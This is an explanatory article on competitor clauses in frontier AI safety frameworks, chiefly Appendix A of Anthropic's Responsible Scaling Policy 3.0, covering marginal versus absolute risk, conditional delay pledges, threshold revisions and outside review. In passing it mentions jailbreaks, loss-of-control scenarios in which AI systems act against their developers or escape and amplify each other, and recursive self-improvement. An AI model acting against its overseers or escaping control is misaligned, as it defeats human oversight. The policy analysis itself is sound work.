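# Competitor clauses in AI developers' safety frameworks after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

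## What is a safety framework, and why would one mention competitors?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it tests its models for severe risks and which safeguards it will apply if a model turns out to be dangerous. Such risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research itself. Most of the best-known frameworks come from frontier developers, which are companies building AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

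These documents mostly cover each developer's own models, but several also contain a competitor clause, which makes the developer's safety duties depend on what other developers do. The reasons for such a clause are easier to understand after seeing how a framework would work if the developer had no competitors.

### The if-then design

Most frameworks center on a conditional promise. In its general form, if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if it needs time to get them there (Karnofsky 2024, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*). The level of capability that triggers this promise is a capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so his paper is an insider's account.

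Its worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can advise a malicious person, back and forth, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Two safeguards then become compulsory. First, the company may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. This is hard because users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules. Second, the company must store the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) where a terrorist group is very unlikely to reach them, since anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A company that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even keep it. In practice this probably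 means pausing development once tests suggest that the threshold is close.

Much therefore depends on the tests, which are not very good. The ideal experiment would give people without expertise some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to build a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins or, more often, sets of questions that are easier than building a weapon. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be much use to a weapon-maker, but a good score doesn't show whether a model would be, and Anthropic's models now do well. In the post that introduced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk from a given model was low, and that it had no strong argument that the risk was high either. *Assessing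 Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, cites an earlier case in which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter set of safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Not every framework follows the full pattern. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers the twelve company frameworks that existed in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some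 cases by adding conditions about competitors.

### How the design spread

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. It hoped for what it calls a "race to the top", in which other companies would adopt similar policies and have reason to strengthen their safeguards. Others soon published frameworks of their own, OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also that May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to writing one by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and four more joined them later. The deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists dated versions of the frameworks, and seven companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, have a first framework or draft dated between 3 and 17 February 2025.

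The number of companies with frameworks then stopped growing. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another GovAI analysis, counted twelve in early 2026, including Anthropic, and Zhu also found twelve in September. Another count gives thirteen because it includes Shanghai AI Lab, which is not a company. Meanwhile, California, New York and the European Union have used the frameworks as a basis for law.

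In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France to publish a full framework. Mistral was among them even though it had signed the Seoul undertaking, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents. A developer that has committed to testing, safeguards and possibly delays is therefore competing with developers that have published no such commitment.

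### Absolute and marginal risk

Suppose a developer has finished a model that, with all its safeguards, has a 1% chance per year of enabling a disaster. A rival's model with the same risk is already on the market. Should the developer release its own model?

A developer can decide by absolute risk, the total chance of severe harm from a model with its safeguards in place. If the developer's limit is, say, 0.1% a year, the model is ten times over it and the answer is no, whatever the rival has done. The developer can also decide by marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what would happen anyway, given other developers' models. The answer then depends on how the two dangers relate.

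If the harms overlap completely, so that anyone the new model would help could have had the same help from the rival's, the risk is 1% both before and after the release. The marginal risk is zero, and the developer may go ahead. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year rises to 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or 1.99%. The marginal risk is then 0.99 percentage points, almost ten times the limit, so the developer may not go ahead under this measure either. The two measures therefore disagree only when the overlap is large. In this example, roughly nine tenths of the new model's danger must duplicate the rival's before the marginal risk falls below the limit.

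How much the risks from two developers' models overlap depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, a large overlap is at least plausible, but Williams and colleagues list three conditions for it. Attackers must know that the rival's model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more damage in combination. Accidental harms, such as bad health advice or a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, grow with the number of people using poorly safeguarded models, so a second such model makes things worse. For loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it, Williams and colleagues expect the risks to add up or even compound. Two models that each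 carry a 1% risk could double the chance of it happening, and escaped systems might amplify each other's behaviour.

Adding up developers' risks can overstate the total danger, though. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post that attacks the concept of marginal risk, acknowledges this in a footnote. If two AI systems go rogue and either would have killed everyone, the second changes nothing. Developers also build their models in similar ways, so if the method itself is unsafe, the models may fail together. A commenter on the post calculated an extreme case in which each developer is 80% likely to build a superhuman system, and the first such system decides the outcome and has a 90% chance of being deadly. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points to an already terrible risk. Independent risks of 1% add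 up almost exactly, but very large ones mostly overlap, so marginal risk can look most reassuring when absolute risk is highest.

The post also objects on moral grounds that a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic does not become acceptable just because a second laboratory is equally careless.

Marginal risk does not have to be measured against a rival's model. A developer can compare its model with what people manage without AI, with its own previous model, or with the technology of some fixed year. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, in the 2025 version of its framework, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A baseline set by rivals' current models rises as rivals release riskier ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper, warns that each new model may then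 look only slightly worse than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same drift as a "boiling frog" dynamic and adds that developers use inconsistent baselines, so there is no common measure that would reveal it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if companies also counted models their rivals have not built yet, each could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

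Marginal risk can still be a reasonable idea in general. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers frameworks especially valuable where a model is more effective than existing tools, and it would be odd to restrict information that any search engine returns. Williams and colleagues also call the general approach sensible, but they object to using competitors as the baseline, which other industries rarely do. They write that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it may cut its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

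### Three kinds of competitor clause

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations in their count (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, sometimes only implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. One reason is the overlap argument, because further safeguards may add little safety for the burden they impose if a competitor has already introduced the same danger. The brief suggests competitive disadvantage as another reason, though no framework it examined stated it openly. Anthropic has since added the argument that a careful company that stops alone may only let less careful ones take the lead.

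Competitor clauses come in three kinds, and they work quite differently. A loosening clause lets a developer lower its own requirements because a rival has weaker ones. An invented example would be:

> "If another developer releases a model with this capability and weaker safeguards, we may reduce our own safeguards for that capability."

OpenAI has a clause of this kind with several conditions attached, and Anthropic had one until February 2026.

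A conditional delay commitment is a promise to delay development or deployment that applies only if rivals are behind or are also safe. In invented policy language:

> "We will delay any model that crosses this threshold until we can show it is safe, provided our rivals are well behind us or have shown that their models are safe too."

Anthropic moved to this form in RSP 3.0. Under such a promise, the duty can lapse even if a rival has released nothing, and a rival catching up may be enough.

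The remaining kind points upwards. A matching clause is a promise to raise safeguards to the level of a rival that does better:

> "If a competitor protects a comparable model more effectively than we do, we will bring our safeguards up to the same standard."

Anthropic added a promise like this in RSP 3.0 as well, for cases where it has strong evidence and the cost is comparable.

Under both the loosening clause and the conditional delay commitment, a company does less when its rivals are careless, but Williams and Freund say the two differ in their starting point. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had not adopted similar ones. Under the new one, it begins from a lower level and goes higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. This difference matters most when the facts about rivals are unclear, as they usually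 are. A developer that must prove a rival's carelessness before loosening its safeguards keeps them while it is in doubt, whereas one that must be sure of its own lead before it delays can carry on.

It is unclear how such clauses affect a race between developers. They could lower every developer to the standard of the least careful one, or they could make restraint possible for companies that would hold back only if others did too. It is also unclear whether voluntary frameworks, with or without these clauses, can keep constraining companies without regulation. A company can remove a promise when it revises its framework, and Anthropic alone had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026.

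## What does Anthropic's policy commit it to when rivals catch up?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out its promises about rivals in less than a page at the end, in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". For each capability threshold, the policy lists Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other developers do, and recommendations for the whole industry, which describe what Anthropic thinks would keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, but Appendix A names the situations in which it will hold itself to them.

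The plans and the recommendations differ most at the threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D). Under the recommendations, a developer at this threshold needs a strong argument that nobody, even with a leading state's backing, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. The same must hold for malicious insiders, including the CEO, and the models must be unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Its own, more modest plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, tests of its models' alignment, and full logs of its AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble.

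Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models it calls "highly capable". In February 2026 it defined such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon but falls short of this level, Appendix A does not require Anthropic to delay, however far ahead of its rivals it is.

### The commitments in Appendix A

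| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence needed | Duty | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or imminently will, and no competitor will soon develop one | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, along the lines of the industry recommendations | Yes, as needed, until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
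| Competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors that have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | "Strong evidence" | Meet or exceed these competitors' overall level of risk reduction | Yes, as needed, until Anthropic reaches that level |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | Make a significant effort to meet or exceed that standard | Not necessarily |

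Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead is easier to end than to trigger. It starts only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model. It ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the policy sets no standard of evidence for that belief. Anthropic defines neither "soon" nor "significant", so it is unclear whether the promise would apply if a rival were six months behind. While the promise applies, it covers development as well as deployment, so withholding a finished model while training its successor might not satisfy it.

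When all the relevant competitors are safe, Anthropic has to measure itself against them "as far as we can tell". Since each of them must already have a strong safety argument, matching them should bring Anthropic to a high standard too. If their standards differ, the wording could require Anthropic to match the best of them or only the weakest.

"General upleveling" is a matching clause that applies at every level of capability. If a rival found a cheap way to block twice as many jailbreaks, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to do as well, but it could keep selling its models in the meantime. A cost condition excludes safeguards that would cost Anthropic much more to introduce than they cost its rival.

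Anthropic judges its lead by what rivals have developed or soon will, and the conditions for delay don't mention releases. A model that a rival keeps in-house or hasn't finished can therefore end the duty to delay. A rival's release doesn't necessarily end it. If that rival and all others at the same level can show that their models are safe, Anthropic must reach their standard before it goes on. Summaries often simplify these conditions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the headline change as Anthropic no longer being committed to holding back potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". This is also too generous to Anthropic in one respect, because it implies that the company would still hold back any dangerous model that nobody else had released. Appendix A contains no such promise below the automated-research threshold.

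### Four cases

If no developer has a highly capable model or is about to develop one, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies. Anthropic must still carry out its own plans and try to match rivals' better safeguards where practical.

Suppose Anthropic develops such a model and has clear evidence that no rival will do so soon. It must delay unless it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. After a four-month delay, say, it may proceed if it has the argument. It may also proceed without the argument if a rival has come so close that Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, even though the model is as dangerous as it was when the delay began.

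If rivals also have highly capable models, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of these rivals can make strong safety arguments, it must do at least as well as they do. If its safeguards are worse than theirs, it must delay until it catches up. This applies whether the rivals have released their models or only use them internally.

Critics worry about the remaining case, in which, for example, five rivals have highly capable models but only four have made strong safety arguments. Anthropic is not in the lead in the sense of Appendix A, because competitors already have such models, and it lacks strong evidence that all these competitors are safe. Neither promise applies, so Anthropic has no duty to delay. The one careless rival that creates this situation need not be the strongest of the five or have many customers. It need not even have finished its model, because Anthropic also counts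 competitors that will soon develop one. But a careless company far behind the frontier doesn't count.

Anthropic could still choose to meet the standard of the four careful companies, and it would have to try to match any better safeguard that one of them had at a comparable cost. It could keep developing and deploying its models while doing so.

### Doubt about rivals

The fifth company in this example may be safe, but Anthropic's duty depends on whether Anthropic has strong evidence of that. Outsiders can't easily tell a company that keeps its safety work secret from one that has done none.

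The standard is hard to reach because Anthropic would need such evidence about every rival. If it were 90% confident that each of five rivals was safe, and their safety were independent, it would be 59% confident (0.9⁵) that all five were safe. To be 95% confident in all five, it would need to be about 99% confident in each. Companies that use similar methods are likely to be safe or unsafe together, so its confidence in all five would probably be somewhat higher than 59%, but adding another company could never raise it.

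Evidence about rivals' capabilities may be even harder to get. Whether a company has crossed the automated-research threshold depends largely on how fast its internal research is moving, which outsiders can't observe. Even METR, which received extensive non-public data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold also involves a doubling, though against a different baseline, and METR's range is too wide to show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic has far less information about OpenAI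 or Google DeepMind than METR had about Anthropic.

Competition also makes it harder for Anthropic to get the evidence from rivals without which it can't establish that either of its promises to delay applies. Anthropic itself redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, and rivals have the same reason to hide theirs.

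Anthropic is therefore free to proceed as long as the facts about its rivals are in doubt. It concedes that the commitments are "necessarily high-level and limited" and that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. It says it will then use its best judgment, which could lead it to delay, but the wording doesn't require it to. Anthropic intends to invest in demonstrations of safety that outsiders can follow, and hopes other developers will too. If more of them do, the promise about safe competitors could take effect more often.

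### What Anthropic owes whatever rivals do

Some of Anthropic's commitments hold even if every rival is careless. Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, the stricter safeguards under which it released Claude Opus 4. The protections against chemical and biological weapons include classifiers (AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content), limits on which users can be exempted from the classifiers, a continual search for jailbreaks, and security controls. Anthropic may change the details as long as the protections stay at least as robust. If a model could help skilled teams create new kinds of weapons, Anthropic will extend equally strong protections to a wider range of uses. It expects, but does not guarantee, that the ASL-3 protections will satisfy its own recommendation to the industry for the lower of its two weapons thresholds.

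The plans for automated AI research are less firm. Anthropic sets its detailed targets in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and calls them public goals that it will grade itself on, rather than "hard commitments". It has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The target was for the system to do at least as well as all the participants together in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find.

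Anthropic has also promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. In them, it must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small because of other developers' models. For each type of threat, it must assess the risk that remains after safeguards. It must also discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold, whether it meets the standard it recommends to the industry, and why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic went ahead because one rival was careless, it would still have to publish this assessment, including any shortfall against its own recommendations.

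A further procedure applies when Anthropic determines that the absolute risk from the industry's AI systems is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. Anthropic must then cover four more topics in the Risk Report:

- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how these comparisons entered into its risk assessment
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy
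- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation

Normally, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and then share it with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the independent body that helps govern Anthropic. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to move forward, the Board and the LTBT must also explicitly approve the report. Anthropic's executives therefore can't rely heavily on rivals' carelessness to justify a decision without persuading people outside management.

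This check has gaps. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role or only a partial one. The Board and the LTBT approve a Risk Report rather than a release, and Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model, so they could be judging the argument for a model that customers are already using. The LTBT also has no veto over the policy itself. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the LTBT.

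### When outsiders must review the reasoning

Anthropic says it is working towards regular public review of its Risk Reports by independent experts. It calls this an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews exist. Its policy requires outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is also "significantly redacted", meaning readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. The requirement therefore doesn't apply to a nearly complete report on a highly capable model, or to a heavily redacted report on models that are dangerous only because they could help with biological weapons.

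When a review is compulsory, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. They see the report with only the redactions Anthropic needs for legal reasons, and they publish their views on the evidence, the reasoning and the public version's redactions. Anthropic must send them the report within a week of submitting it to the Board and the LTBT, and it asks for their comments within 30 days. The Board and the LTBT may therefore decide before the reviewers have finished. Anthropic writes that it may later require the review to come first.

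The LTBT can also ask for a review that the rules don't otherwise require. Version 3.2 of the policy gave it this power on 29 April 2026, along with regular briefings and the right to approve reviewers. Until then, Anthropic only had to consult it about the choice of reviewers. The power to ask for a review is probably the most useful change of the spring, since the LTBT doesn't have to wait for Anthropic to classify a model as highly capable.

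Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) weakens another check, which partly relies on employees to object if a public report leaves out too much. Earlier versions gave the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to show it to at least 200 of them and give the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public report, and it allows different reviewers to take different sections as long as someone reviews each one.

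In an outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic's policy makes outside review compulsory only when Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, which it had not done at that time.

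### Four revisions and a moving threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 without changing the triggers or duties in Appendix A. In version 3.1, dated 2 April, it added a passage above them to say that the commitments don't stop it from taking precautions in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases they don't cover. Anthropic explained that this had always been true but that readers had found the original wording unclear. The passage creates no new duty, because Anthropic can consider a pause and decide against it. But it makes clear that Appendix A isn't a promise to keep going whenever a rival is careless. Anthropic did later pause one activity, the release of advanced models, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November.

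In version 3.3, dated 26 May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help skilled teams cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. The new one covers models that could replace the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit to develop weapons whose effects could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The promises to delay don't depend on this threshold, so they did not change.

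They do depend on the definition of automated AI research, which Anthropic rewrote twice. The February wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could mean that AI doubles the pace at which capabilities improve or only that it doubles researchers' productivity. Researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily produce twice as much progress, so the second reading would be easier to satisfy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses the pace of progress and gives two ways of reaching the threshold.

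One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend could lead to still faster progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean two ninefold gains in one year, or about 81-fold (9 × 9).

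In July, Anthropic added a requirement that progress also be twice as fast as the fastest it had seen sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Suppose that the best sustained pace in that earlier period, on some measure of capability, was 10 points a year. Other sources of progress then slow, so that this year's gain would be 6 points without AI but is 12 with it. This meets the speed test as worded in April, because 12 is twice 6, but not as worded in July, which also requires a gain of 20 points.

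Anthropic made this change to exclude cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. Anthropic writes that the threshold should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI at an increasing rate. The threshold has been hard to put into practice. Continued progress must now also seem "likely" to bring further acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

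Each revision has a sensible technical reason, but the April decision in favour of the stricter reading and the July changes both made the speed test harder to meet. That postpones the point at which Anthropic might owe a delay or an outside review. The words "observe or expect", added in April, have the opposite effect, because Anthropic can now meet the test based on a forecast.

Small differences in measurement can matter here. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the report's private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

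On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The next day, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

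The two statements still leave a problem for Appendix A, because its promises to delay apply to highly capable models, and Anthropic has now met the threshold through a trend without naming any model that crosses it. The promise for when Anthropic is in the lead also covers models that it "will imminently develop", so it could already apply if such a model is close. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't identify the future models or give a date for them. Even if one is imminent, Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it also has clear evidence that no rival will soon follow, or strong evidence that every rival at that level is safe. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

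Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision, and on 12 November the latest entry on Anthropic's policy page was the August Risk Report, so version 3.4 still appeared to be in force. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a goal in Anthropic's October roadmap to produce a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed, not only when to hold back a particular model.

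## Why did Anthropic make its pause pledge conditional, and what do critics say?

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever it couldn't make them safe enough. The promise always had an exception for reckless actors elsewhere, which version 2 of the policy made much wider. Version 3.0 replaced the promise with a much narrower one, under which Anthropic must pause only in the cases that Appendix A describes.

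### The exceptions in versions 1 and 2

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling (making its models more capable), delay deployment, or both, whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The only exception was "a situation of extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor, like a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help with the defence. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would have to make its case publicly as far as possible.

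A merely careless competitor would not have met this description, and a footnote elsewhere in version 1.0 dealt with that case directly. Anthropic could lower a model's safety level if, for example, dangerous information became more widely available, but not if the information came from other companies' language models. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

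Version 2, of October 2024, broadened the exception. The last text before the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), has it in a footnote to the rule on how Anthropic may amend the policy. The footnote applies if three things are true of another developer at the frontier:

- it "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds
- it has not put in place measures "equivalent to the Required Safeguards"
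- its actions therefore "pose a serious risk for the world"

Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

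This is a loosening clause, and it rests on the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic had rejected a year earlier. An ordinary rival with weaker safeguards could now trigger it without having released anything, and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first. Anthropic kept part of its old position by still comparing the help its models gave to would-be weapon-makers with the online resources of 2023, so a rival's model couldn't affect whether Anthropic's model had crossed that threshold. It could, however, affect which safeguards Anthropic then had to apply.

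METR had proposed a similar exception in a September 2023 post, which Karnofsky (2026) quotes at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. METR's version required a company to exhaust its other options first, including intensive advocacy for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's footnote was less strict, since it allowed the company to lobby for regulation after deciding to lower its safeguards.

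### What version 3.0 reversed

Williams and Freund point out that the footnote made all of Anthropic's earlier commitments conditional in principle. In their view, version 3.0 made the conditions more prominent and reversed the default, from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower to weaker ones that it raises only in certain cases.

Version 2.2 required a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress to have, at a minimum, security good enough to stop states from stealing its weights. If a careless rival had reached the same level, Anthropic could have settled for less, but it would have had to decide to do so, admit the danger and start lobbying. Version 3.0 only recommends security of roughly this standard to the industry, so Anthropic would not need an exception to settle for less. If it relies on marginal risk, it may have to describe its advocacy in a Risk Report, whereas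 the footnote in version 2.2 obliged it to carry out that advocacy and invest significantly in it.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic gives its main reasons in the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Karnofsky adds others in his post. Together they amount to the following argument:

1. The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do.
2. If a careful company pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
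3. The company that pauses loses its ability to do safety research and to work for the public benefit.
4. If crossing a threshold would force a company to pause, the company is tempted to find that it hasn't crossed it.
5. A company therefore shouldn't promise in advance to pause regardless of what others do.

Karnofsky is an interested party. He has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025 and is married to its president. One commenter on LessWrong was astonished that other critics hadn't mentioned the money at stake. But Karnofsky is frank about what went wrong, and some of the reasons he gives are less flattering to Anthropic than the official ones.

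The first three premises are reasons against pausing alone, but the old footnote already allowed for the situation they describe. To justify replacing the pledge, Anthropic needs the fourth premise or some other reason why a pledge with an exception was unworkable. Anthropic gives another reason in its announcement, arguing that a single company might find the higher levels of safeguards impossible to reach. RAND calls its top level of security "currently not possible" and expects that a company would need help from the national security community to reach it. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the model weights against states in that time without a pause, potentially lasting years, or restrictions with much the same effect. Anthropic could have defined the higher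 levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

The policy attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which everyone would be better off if all developers held back but none can safely do so alone. Karnofsky, however, doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, and he says the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws. He argues that today's situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each gain by betraying the other but would both do better by cooperating, because some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would do that too, so he presumably means that these companies wouldn't want a joint halt either. If he is right, promises that depend on rivals' good behaviour will rarely take effect, and he does expect both the benefits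 and the harms of Appendix A to be "pretty low".

### Would a lone pause achieve anything?

When Anthropic made this argument, no careful developer had yet paused while careless ones raced ahead. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation "has not yet arisen", and kept the sentence in the July version. The second and third premises are therefore forecasts, and their strength depends on how long the pause would last. Under version 1.0, Anthropic's partners would have kept their access to existing models during a pause, while its staff worked on the missing safeguards. A few months of this would hardly have ended Anthropic's safety research, but several years might have, because its researchers would have been studying models far behind the frontier. Version 2.2 no longer contained the financial promise, and required only procedures and exercises to prepare for a pause.

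Williams and Freund object that a pause would be persuasive because the company would give up revenue and its place in the race. That sacrifice would show that the company believes its own warnings, and it could have moved others to tackle the collective action problem. Williams and Freund don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high and defends deployment anyway.

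Karnofsky replies that the pause would probably come too early to persuade anyone. He describes a "grey zone", which may be vast, between the point where a company can no longer show that its model is safe and the point where it can convince others that the model is dangerous. He gives the example of biological risk, where Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after it switched on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, despite a well-funded randomised trial. He thinks a company that stopped then would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He adds that a company leading the race can propose a draw more credibly than one that has fallen behind.

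This is a good argument against the old trigger. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold whenever it couldn't show otherwise, so the policy could have forced a pause in the grey zone. The argument is weaker against pausing once the evidence of danger is strong. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, which he describes in a private document, but he has very little confidence that anyone could define them well enough for a commitment. Neither side had much evidence about how governments would react. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic decided in November to pause the general release of new advanced models. That decision may provide some evidence, although stopping releases is a smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping development as well.

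### Did the threat of a pause help or distort safety work?

The fourth premise rests mainly on Karnofsky's own experience. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because its policy would then have required a pause or slowdown, and he saw little public benefit in such a declaration. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, so his account is evidence of the pressure but not of a bad decision.

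Anthropic could also have dealt with the temptation by letting someone else decide. Williams and Freund complain that under version 3.0 the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Karnofsky replies that suitable outside judges are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. Government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company's practices. If a reviewer were unreasonable, Anthropic would struggle to answer without revealing confidential details. He still thinks outside review should ideally become compulsory at a somewhat lower capability level than it does now.

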